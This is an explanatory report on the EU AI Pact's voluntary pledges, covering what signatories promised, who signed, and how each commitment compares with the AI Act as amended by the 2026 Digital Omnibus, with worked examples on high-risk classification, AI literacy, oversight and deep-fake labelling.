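# The EU AI Pact pledges: what signatories promised and how it maps onto the AI Act

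## What the AI Pact is and what signing it binds a company to

The EU AI Pact is a voluntary scheme that the European Commission runs to help organisations prepare for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules apply later, in stages that now run to 2028. A company that signs the Pact's pledges promises to start some of the work early. The AI Office, a body within the Commission that also enforces parts of the Act, drafted the pledges and collects the signatures.

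The European Commission divides the scheme into two pillars. Pillar I is an open network that companies, non-profits, academics and civil servants can join. Members follow webinars on the Act and share their internal policies, and the AI Office learns from them where they are struggling. Pillar II consists of pledges by companies that provide or deploy AI systems. A company can take part in the Pact through Pillar I without making any pledges. The Commission's *AI Pact marks one year* reported in December 2025 that the Pact had 3,265 participating organisations, and more than 230 had made pledges.

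Every signatory makes three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, map AI systems likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. Signatories may add any of 17 optional commitments, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for organisations that use them.

### The law the pledges anticipate

Duties under the AI Act depend on how much harm an AI system could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use under strict requirements, including ones on data quality, logging and human oversight. The third level covers systems such as chatbots and image generators, where the main duty is to tell people that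 they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. Most AI systems pose minimal risk and carry almost no duties.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, which have different deadlines. The first is through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The second is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. If a product covered by those laws needs a third-party safety assessment, AI is high-risk when it is the product itself or a safety component of it. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

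Most of the AI Act's duties apply to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. Many large firms are both. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run. The EU AI Office (2024) excluded these models from the pledges in a footnote that leaves them to codes of practice.

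The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output in machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records the one-year delay for Annex I.

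| Rules | Apply from | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

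### How the pledges came about

The Commission issued a first call for interest in November 2023, before the Act had passed. More than 550 organisations responded, according to Privacy World (2024), a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The plan at that stage was fairly demanding. Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*, written in the run-up to the June 2024 European elections, described a Pillar II in which companies would share the concrete actions they had committed to and report progress "on a regular basis".

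Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* on 8 July that the Commission had postponed its June and July workshops on a first draft until the autumn, with no set timeline, because of more urgent matters. But the delay was short, and the Commission promoted the Pact again on 22 July and circulated draft commitments, with comments due by 21 August and a workshop on 4 September. Interest had grown to some 700 companies by 1 August, as Kroet reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*, and the Commission was promising participants a new draft with a broader scope. The first companies signed on 25 September 2024.

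The Commission says stakeholders' comments helped shape the final version. It is hard to tell how much they changed, because this comparison relies on Privacy World's summary of the July draft. Both versions set core commitments on the same three subjects for all signatories, then list separate commitments for developers and deployers. Two phrases in the final text are missing from the summary. The governance strategy must also "work towards future compliance with the AI Act", which makes that commitment a little firmer, and companies must map high-risk systems only "to the extent feasible", which makes that commitment weaker. Either phrase could already have been in the draft, since a summary can easily omit a qualifier.

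The final pledges require less reporting than originally planned. In July 2024, Privacy World listed "templates and monitoring schemes" among the plans for Pillar II and described pledges that would contain concrete actions and a timeline for adopting them. The Commission's own page still describes the pledges that way, but the text companies sign has no timeline for individual actions and no monitoring scheme. It gives companies "the opportunity" to tell the public, in general terms, how they intend to fulfil the pledges, and it replaces regular reporting with a single report.

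### Who signed and who stayed out

The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories, and Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* put their number at 115. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. DigiTimes noted that two other AI companies, Europe's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere, had also signed. Heise's *Preparing for AI Act* also lists SAP, Airbus, Porsche, the big telecoms operators and the American data-analysis company Palantir.

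Meta, Apple and the French developer Mistral were not on the list of signatories. Morucci (2024) singled out Meta and Apple in the headline of *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*. DigiTimes noted that TikTok and Anthropic were also absent, and the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that X was. Commission spokesperson Thomas Régnier told reporters that private companies "are entitled to make their own decisions".

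Meta did not join immediately because it was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time", a spokesperson said, adding that it might join later, as Reuters reported in The Star's *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024). This reason is slightly odd, since the core commitments are largely compliance work. The Observatory attributed the refusals of Meta, Apple and X to scepticism about the EU's AI laws. Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) suggested a technical obstacle, because outsiders can repurpose Meta's open Llama models with little control from Meta, which makes the risks harder to map. The pledge text only weakly supports that suggestion. Signatories map the AI systems they provide or deploy, only as far as feasible, and the pledges don't cover the duties specific to general-purpose models.

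Companies faced no penalty for not signing. The pressure to sign was reputational. Bloomberg cited a precedent from 2023, when Twitter left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of technology, publicly told the company that it could run but not hide. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a lawyer at Linklaters, told Bloomberg that companies that didn't sign risked "being singled out for not joining".

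A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the list of signatories would grow, and it has since roughly doubled to more than 230. In July 2026 it still had no entry for Meta, Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok or X, although the Commission warns that new signatories can take time to appear. The page gave the same total, "more than 230", as in December 2025, so either few companies joined in those months or nobody updated the number.

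### What the wording commits a signatory to

The pledge text is about three pages long, and a few phrases near the top of each list determine how strong the commitments below them are. Signatories "agree to make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the three core commitments.

Because the pledge asks only for "best efforts", a company that tried seriously and failed has still kept it, and the AI Office did not define what counts as trying. The words "contribute to" loosen the promise further. The AI Office explains that some organisations cannot meet a commitment themselves because of their place in the AI value chain, so they may declare that they will contribute "to the best of their ability". That is reasonable for, say, a hospital that cannot alter the software it has bought. However, the operative sentence gives every signatory the same choice without requiring them to show that they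 need it.

The optional commitments also apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". Of the three core commitments, only the mapping of high-risk systems has its own feasibility condition. The developers' pledge on mitigating risks includes the condition twice, once in the introduction to the list and once in the item itself. A developer who picks that pledge promises best efforts to meet the commitment or contribute to meeting it, and both those efforts and the risk reduction are required only so far as feasible.

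Companies can sign only the three core pledges and add others later. The Commission reported in September 2024 that more than half of the first signatories had made additional pledges.

The Commission states that the pledges impose no legal obligations on participants, and their text contains no complaints procedure, sanctions or provision for removing a company from the list. By contrast, under Article 75b, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, a company that the AI Office is investigating can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding by decision and fine the company for breaking them. The AI Office also collected the Pact pledges, but that alone does not make them binding under Article 75b.

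Two undertakings in the text are not qualified by "best efforts." Signatories consent to the AI Office publishing the commitments they intend to meet, and to a report on the outcome twelve months after publication. The sentence on reporting is ungrammatical and could mean that the AI Office does the reporting. The Commission has taken it to mean that the companies do, but it describes them as "invited" to report publicly, at an event on 15 December 2025. The text doesn't require a specific format for the report or an outside check on it.

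A signatory would find it hard to do nothing, because it has publicly signed a list of intentions and customers or journalists can ask about its progress. This pressure comes from publicity, but it may be useful for a company that would otherwise have left the AI Act until the last minute.

### When each promise runs out

The pledges run from the day a company submits its commitments until "the entry into application of the relevant provisions of the AI Act". The clause gives no dates. On a plain reading, each pledge lapses separately, when the matching legal rule starts to apply.

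A pledge ends when the corresponding rule in the AI Act starts to apply, even if the rule is not yet being enforced. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025, so the first signatories' literacy pledge lasted a little over four months. Anyone who signed after that date promised best efforts on something the law already required. Enforcement of the duty began only on 2 August 2026, days after the Omnibus had softened it.

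The transparency pledges, such as those on chatbots and deepfakes, lasted about 22 months for the first signatories and largely ended on 2 August 2026. The marking pledge is a partial exception because, although Article 50(2), the marking rule, applied from that date, providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. For them, the pledge could be said to have ended on either date, and both have now passed.

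The high-risk pledges, by contrast, became longer. The AI Office tied the end of the pledge window to an event rather than a calendar date, so postponing the rules also extended the pledges. For a company that signed in September 2024, the pledge period for Annex III systems grew by 16 months, from about 22 months to 38, and the period for Annex I systems grew by a year, from about 34 months to 46. Signatories did not have to agree to the extension. The wording does not support a company that objects that it signed with the old timetable in mind, and because the pledge has no legal force, there is little to dispute.

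The end date of the governance strategy pledge is harder to determine, because no single article of the Act requires such a strategy. The pledge probably ends on 2 August 2028, when the last of the high-risk rules apply. The Commission accepts new signatures until the Act fully applies, which suggests the same date.

Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules will generally not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The optional pledges hold only "where relevant in light of future obligations", so a provider could argue that they never covered a system with no future obligations. One could also argue that they did, because nobody can be sure in advance that a design will stay the same, and the commitment to map high-risk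 systems has no "where relevant" condition.

Although the window is now longer, the pledge text does not require a second report. The event of 15 December 2025 took place after the literacy pledge had lapsed and well before the high-risk rules apply. After that event, companies with Annex III systems remain under their high-risk pledges for almost two years, until 2 December 2027, and companies with Annex I systems for more than two and a half years.

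## The three core commitments: governance strategy, high-risk mapping and AI literacy

Of the three core commitments, only AI literacy closely matches a duty that the AI Act places on every provider and deployer. The Act requires a formal management system only from providers of high-risk systems. It does not require any company to map all its AI systems, although a company without such a map will struggle to know which duties it has.

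### The governance strategy

The AI Office (2024) asks signatories to "adopt an AI governance strategy" with two aims: promoting the use of AI within the company, and working towards compliance with the Act. The text does not define a governance strategy or list what one should contain, and companies do not have to publish theirs.

The first aim, promoting the uptake of AI, is a little surprising in a text about preparing for regulation. It is among the Act's general purposes, but no article obliges a company to use more AI. If the pledge is read literally, a signatory whose strategy was to keep AI out of most of its work would fall short of it, however carefully the company followed the law.

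The second aim commits signatories only to work towards compliance, which a company can do for years without complying. The European Commission's overview of the Act describes the Pact in stronger terms, as an invitation "to comply with the key obligations of the AI Act".

The closest legal duty is in Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system made up of written policies, procedures and instructions. These must include a strategy for regulatory compliance, which roughly matches the second half of the pledge. They must also cover testing, data management, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff. A vendor of credit-scoring software must meet all of these requirements, but they don't apply to a bank that buys the software or a company whose only product is a spam filter.

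The European Union adjusted these rules for smaller companies in the 2026 Omnibus. Article 17 already tied the effort required to the provider's size, and it now names small and medium-sized firms, and those that have just outgrown that category, as the main beneficiaries. Small and medium-sized firms can also use a simplified quality management system, an option previously reserved for microenterprises. Providers must still be rigorous enough for their AI systems to comply with the Act.

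Companies that wrote their strategies in 2024 had few models to follow. The European Parliament's research service reported that the first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Once such a standard is listed in the Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Signatories that provide no high-risk systems could still use the quality management standard to structure their governance strategies.

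A strategy for both adopting AI and complying with the AI Act would probably set out who approves new AI tools, which uses are not allowed, who tracks the Act's deadlines and who is responsible for mistakes. The pledge leaves all of this to the company. A signatory with no strategy has clearly not kept the commitment, and a strategy that covers adoption but ignores the Act would meet only half of it. But a two-page policy that the board has approved would probably be enough, because the pledge sets no minimum standard.

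### The high-risk map

Signatories also promise to "carry out to the extent feasible a mapping" of the AI systems they provide or deploy "in areas that would be considered high-risk under the AI Act". The closest provision in the Act is Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. The mapping prepares a company to apply Article 6, because it can classify only the systems it knows it has.

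The European Commission was late with its guidance on Article 6, which was due by 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission had extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

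Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, a note from the law firm Skadden, expect the guidelines to influence how authorities classify systems and suggest that companies review how they map their uses of AI. The first signatories pledged almost 20 months before the draft guidelines appeared, so they may well need to redo early maps. The pledge mentions only "a mapping" and does not require signatories to update it.

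#### Inventory and role

Mapping starts with an inventory of AI systems. The Act's definition covers only machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule written by a person, such as rejecting any form with an empty field, probably falls outside it. AI features inside software that a company bought for other reasons are harder to find, and the words "to the extent feasible" would most plausibly excuse leaving them out.

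The company then works out whether it is the provider or the deployer of each system. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a vendor clearly rules out recruitment as a use of its general-purpose chatbot, but an employer uses it to score job applicants anyway. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system even though it did not build the chatbot. If the vendor instead markets the chatbot as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not prevent this if the vendor's examples and advertising promote them.

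#### The product test in Annex I

Whether an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component", a term the European Union narrowed in July 2026. The old definition covered any component with a "safety function" without defining that term. Legislators thought this could make more systems high-risk than the danger justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, automation, service efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control does not qualify.

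This exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety. Such a system counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. Software that reduces a lift's electricity use would normally fall outside the definition, but not if a fault in it could injure passengers. A company therefore has to consider what happens when a system fails as well as what it is for.

The product must also need a third-party safety assessment. Since the Omnibus, an assessment required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of a machine manufacturer's duties for AI will come from the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission has to amend in time for 2 August 2028. AI in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6, so a robot manufacturer should keep such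 systems on its high-risk map.

#### The use test in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, which the Commission can change only through a formal legal act. Under Annex III, a system qualifies as high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of these uses, so being used in a school or a personnel department is not enough.

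Whether a person takes the final decision makes no difference at the mapping stage. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. This rules out what is probably the most tempting reason for leaving a tool off the map.

Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a system that has a listed use but does not materially influence decisions. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

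- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as flagging incomplete forms so that staff can send them back.
- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the language of a promotion report that a manager has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
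- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by giving an official the legal provisions relevant to benefit claims.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks its input, or labels documents "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, suggests as a rule of thumb for employers that a tool is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career, livelihood or rights, and probably isn't if it is purely logistical, informational or retrospective and doesn't shape outcomes.

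Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk rules, but they have to document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. A deployer mapping its high-risk systems has to find out what the provider decided, and the Commission encourages deployers to check the database.

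The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule also applies when the people profiled are not the applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, which could normally qualify for the exemption, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. In a similar example from the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, the tool works only with anonymised records and keeps its exemption.

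#### An employer with four tools

Suppose an employer has bought four AI tools: one that ranks CVs, one that converts job applications into a standard format, a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and a spam filter.

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, and the AI Act Service Desk describes an almost identical tool. Recruiters in that example can override the rankings, but the rankings are still a primary input to their decisions and could place women or people with disabilities lower. The exemption would not apply anyway if the tool evaluates candidates' personal data to predict their job performance, because that is profiling.

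The reformatting tool also processes job applications but does not evaluate them. The European Commission says that converting file formats may count as a preparatory task, so the vendor could probably exempt the tool. The Service Desk similarly exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks, but the slip does not affect the result. However, if the formatter is a module of the ranking system and feeds its scores, the Commission would assess the two as a single system, and the formatter would lose its exemption.

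The customer chatbot's use is not listed in Annex III, although transparency duties apply to it. A telephone version that inferred from callers' voices whether they were angry would be listed, as an emotion recognition system. Inferring anger from typed text would not make it one, because typed words are not biometric data. The spam filter is not high-risk either. It might occasionally filter out a job application, but classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and the filter is not intended to sort applicants.

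| Tool | Annex III area | High-risk? | Covered by the mapping pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranking | Employment | Yes | Yes |
| Application reformatting | Employment | Probably exempt if separate from the ranking tool | Yes, on the wording |
| Customer chatbot | None | No | No |
| Spam filter | None | No | No |

The reformatting tool belongs on the map because signatories promised to map systems in high-risk "areas", the Act's word for the eight headings of Annex III. The map can therefore include systems that later prove exempt. The Commission's short summaries describe the task as identifying systems likely to be high-risk, which would let the employer leave the tool out. The broader reading follows the pledge's wording more closely and is more useful, because a company that has listed the tool will notice if the vendor adds a scoring feature next year.

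A signatory would struggle to argue that it had kept this commitment if it had made no inventory, or had listed only the AI it sells and not the AI it uses. Leaving out the CV-ranking tool because a recruiter makes the final choice would also be an error, though perhaps an honest one before May 2026. Given the feasibility condition, an incomplete map does not in itself break the commitment.

### AI literacy

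The third promise is to "promote awareness and AI literacy" among staff and "other persons dealing with AI systems on their behalf", such as contractors. Signatories have to take account of what these people already know, the context in which they use AI, and the people its use affects. The Commission's summary of this commitment also refers to "ethical and responsible AI development", but those words are not in the pledge. The commitment concerns only training, so a company can meet it and still build a bad product.

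Almost all of the pledge's wording comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, but the AI Office left out the most demanding part. The original article required companies to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, while the pledge does not mention a level. While the original article applied, a signatory could therefore keep its promise to the Commission and still fall short of the law.

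The European Union rewrote the article in July 2026, and the law now resembles the pledge.

| | Pledge | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | "promote awareness and AI literacy" | take measures to "ensure, to their best extent" | take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level required | None stated | "a sufficient level" | No guarantee of a specific level for any individual |
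| Legally binding? | No | Yes | Yes |

The legislators gave two main reasons for the change. Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit all types of providers and deployers, and data indicated that the duty added to compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators also argued that literacy should be a strategic priority for companies "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". They did not list the Pact as a reason, so the similarity does not show that the pledge served as a model.

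These reasons are only partly convincing. The original duty already depended on context and required companies to act only "to their best extent", so a small firm with one chatbot could presumably have met it with modest training. The more likely problem was that nobody could say what "sufficient" meant, and the new wording removes that uncertainty. The argument about strategic priorities is weaker, because even if companies ought to train their staff whatever the law requires, that is no reason for the law to require less.

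The amended article still obliges companies to act, and it also adds duties for public bodies. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the board of member states' representatives must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, suggests how organisations could take adequate measures. They would first establish who works with which AI systems, for what purpose and at what risk. They would then design measures to suit those people, record and evaluate them, and repeat the training when the technology or its use changes. Self-study, workshops and longer courses are all acceptable, whether run in-house or by an outside provider. Organisations do not need outside certification or an AI officer.

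The Bundesnetzagentur recommends training staff in stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including how large language models work and what can go wrong. They then learn about the systems their organisation uses and how the law classifies them, and finally receive training for their own roles.

The employer with four tools would spend most of its effort on training recruiters. They need to understand what a CV score measures, how it might disadvantage some candidates and when to disregard it. An outside recruitment agency that uses the ranking tool on the employer's behalf needs the same training. Customer service staff need to know what the chatbot gets wrong, but few people need training on the spam filter. The inventory behind the high-risk map is a good starting point, but the map alone is too narrow because the literacy duty applies to AI systems at every level of risk,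 including the chatbot.

A signatory that did nothing would break both the pledge and the law. One that sent every employee the same introductory video is harder to judge. The video would promote awareness, but both texts require companies to consider people's existing knowledge and the context in which they use AI, and giving recruiters and warehouse staff the same video suggests that the company did not. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record each measure's type, content, length and participants so that they can prove compliance at any time. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. That risk remains even though the law no longer requires a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

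## The optional commitments and the AI Act articles behind them

Beyond the core commitments, a signatory can choose from ten pledges for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them. The AI Office cites no articles of the AI Act in these pledges, so the matches in the table are unofficial analysis. The table pairs each pledge with the closest provision of the amended Act, using the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last column compares only what the pledge and the law cover, leaving out the "best efforts" and feasibility conditions that make every pledge weaker than a legal duty.

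| For | Promise in brief | Closest provision | Pledge compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Set up processes to identify foreseeable risks | Article 9(2)(a) | Narrower: no evaluation of the risks found |
| Developers | Develop policies for high-quality datasets | Article 10 | Narrower: no criteria for the data |
| Developers | Build logging into all or some systems | Article 12 | Narrower: the developer chooses the systems |
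| Developers | Inform deployers about proper use, capabilities, limitations and risks | Article 13 | Narrower: no detailed list of contents |
| Developers | Take concrete measures for human oversight of high-risk systems | Article 14 | Roughly equal, with less detail |
| Developers | Adopt policies and processes to mitigate risks | Article 9(2)(d) and 9(5) | Roughly equal: refers back to the Act's requirements |
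| Developers | Design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Article 50(1) | Roughly equal |
| Developers | Make AI-generated content marked and detectable | Article 50(2) | Narrower: no standard for how well the marking works |
| Developers | Give deployers the means to label AI-generated content, including deep fakes | No provider duty; supports Article 50(4) | Wider |
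| Developers | Give deployers the means to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | No provider duty; supports Article 50(4) | Wider |
| Deployers | Map risks to fundamental rights | Article 27 | Wider in who does it, narrower in what it contains |
| Deployers | Take concrete measures for human oversight of high-risk systems | Article 26(2) | Roughly equal, with less detail |
| Deployers | Label AI-generated content, including deep fakes | Article 50(4), first subparagraph | Wider: not limited to deep fakes |
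| Deployers | Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Article 50(4), second subparagraph | Roughly equal |
| Deployers | Ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI | No general deployer duty; Article 50(1) binds providers | Wider |
| Deployers | Explain AI-assisted decisions that harm people | Articles 86 and 26(11) | Wider: no request needed |
| Deployers | Inform workers and their representatives about AI at work | Article 26(7) | Roughly equal, possibly wider |

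All five narrower pledges apply to developers, and four of them correspond to technical requirements for high-risk systems. The wider pledges are mostly about telling people that AI is involved.

Several pledges apply to "relevant AI systems", a term the AI Office did not define. The two oversight pledges mention high-risk systems, so "relevant" presumably means something broader. However, if the optional pledges exclude systems with no future obligations, the ones on risks, data and notice to workers cover little beyond high-risk systems.

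### Data, logging and instructions

A developer can keep the data pledge by writing policies, but Article 10 applies to the datasets themselves. They must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. A vendor of CV-ranking software could keep the pledge by writing a good data policy and still fall short of Article 10 if it trained its product on hiring records that include few women.

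Checking for such bias often requires sensitive data, such as candidates' ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing. The Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to deployers and to other AI systems through a new Article 4a. The change is also meant to let providers use the exception while preparing for the high-risk rules, so a signatory can work on its data pledge before Article 10 applies. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

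The logging pledge covers "all or certain AI systems", so a developer can start with one product. Under Article 12, every high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

The pledge on informing deployers similarly covers the right subjects but sets no minimum level of detail. Article 13 requires instructions that include the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A company could keep the pledge with a short product description, but an employer would need the fuller instructions to judge whether a CV-ranking tool disadvantages older applicants.

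### Human oversight

When the Commission announced the first signatories in September 2024, it highlighted three subjects from the optional list: human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of certain AI-generated content. The oversight pledge is the same for developers and deployers, but the AI Act gives them different oversight tasks.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Either way, the people in charge must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

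- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a CV-ranking tool, the vendor might show recruiters which factors produced a score and let them change the order of candidates. The employer would choose recruiters who understand the scores and have the authority to depart from the ranking. If recruiters have 20 seconds per application, or need a manager's permission to reject a recommendation, the employer has probably not given them enough authority or support.

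The words "concrete measures" make this one of the firmer optional pledges. A developer should be able to point to a function or an instruction, and a deployer to a person with a defined role. The law is more specific for some uses. With remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

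### Risk mitigation

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Providers must identify and analyse risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. They must repeat the process as data from actual use comes in. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

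The AI Office split this process into two pledges that developers can choose separately. A company that chose only the first would promise to look for risks but not to reduce them.

The mitigation pledge is stronger than the phrase "policies and processes" suggests, because these must be "in line with the relevant obligations and requirements" of the Act. Under Article 9, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for those it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The CV-ranking vendor might stop the software from penalising career breaks, then flag unreliable scores for manual review, and finally teach recruiters about the remaining weaknesses.

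The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A signatory could reasonably treat these duties as part of its mitigation pledge, although the AI Office did not say so explicitly.

Deployers can pledge to map risks to fundamental rights, but they have no pledge to mitigate those risks. The mapping resembles the impact assessment in Article 27, which applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems. An ordinary private employer with a CV-ranking tool does not have to do this assessment, but it would be promising to map the tool's risks if it signed the pledge.

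The legal assessment is more thorough than the pledge, which covers only the risks and the people who face them. A bank using a credit-scoring system, for example, must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what could harm them. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the Omnibus, a deployer can reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

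### Labelling for people and marking for machines

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated output with signals that software can detect, and deployers to label certain content for people. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer cannot rely on the provider's marking to meet its labelling duty, because people would need a tool to detect the marking, and a label has to be visible or audible without one.

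This makes the two pledges on labelling tools useful. The Act does not require a company that sells an image generator to offer a button that adds a visible notice, but a signatory to the first of these pledges promises to provide a button or some other way to do this. The customer is still responsible for using it.

The guidelines also clarify the promise to label content "clearly and distinguishably". People must be able to notice the label, understand it and tell it apart from its surroundings no later than when they first encounter the content. A notice in the terms of use does not qualify. A label at the start of a video may not be enough if viewers are likely to join midway.

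#### Deep fakes

Under the Act's definition, which the AI Office adopted, a deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The deployer must consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, including children and others who may be easier to mislead.

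The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic synthetic influencer can be a deep fake even though no such person exists. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it more narrowly.

Minor edits usually do not create a deep fake. An advertiser can place a real car against an AI-generated background without a label if the picture does not mislead people about the car. If AI makes the car look better than it is, the picture can be a deep fake.

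#### Text that someone has reviewed

The text rule applies when a deployer publishes AI-generated or manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. These include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments that merit public debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision and investor information on a listed company's website. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel or a consultant's private advice to a client.

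Both the pledge and the law exempt text that has passed human review if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system review the first is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

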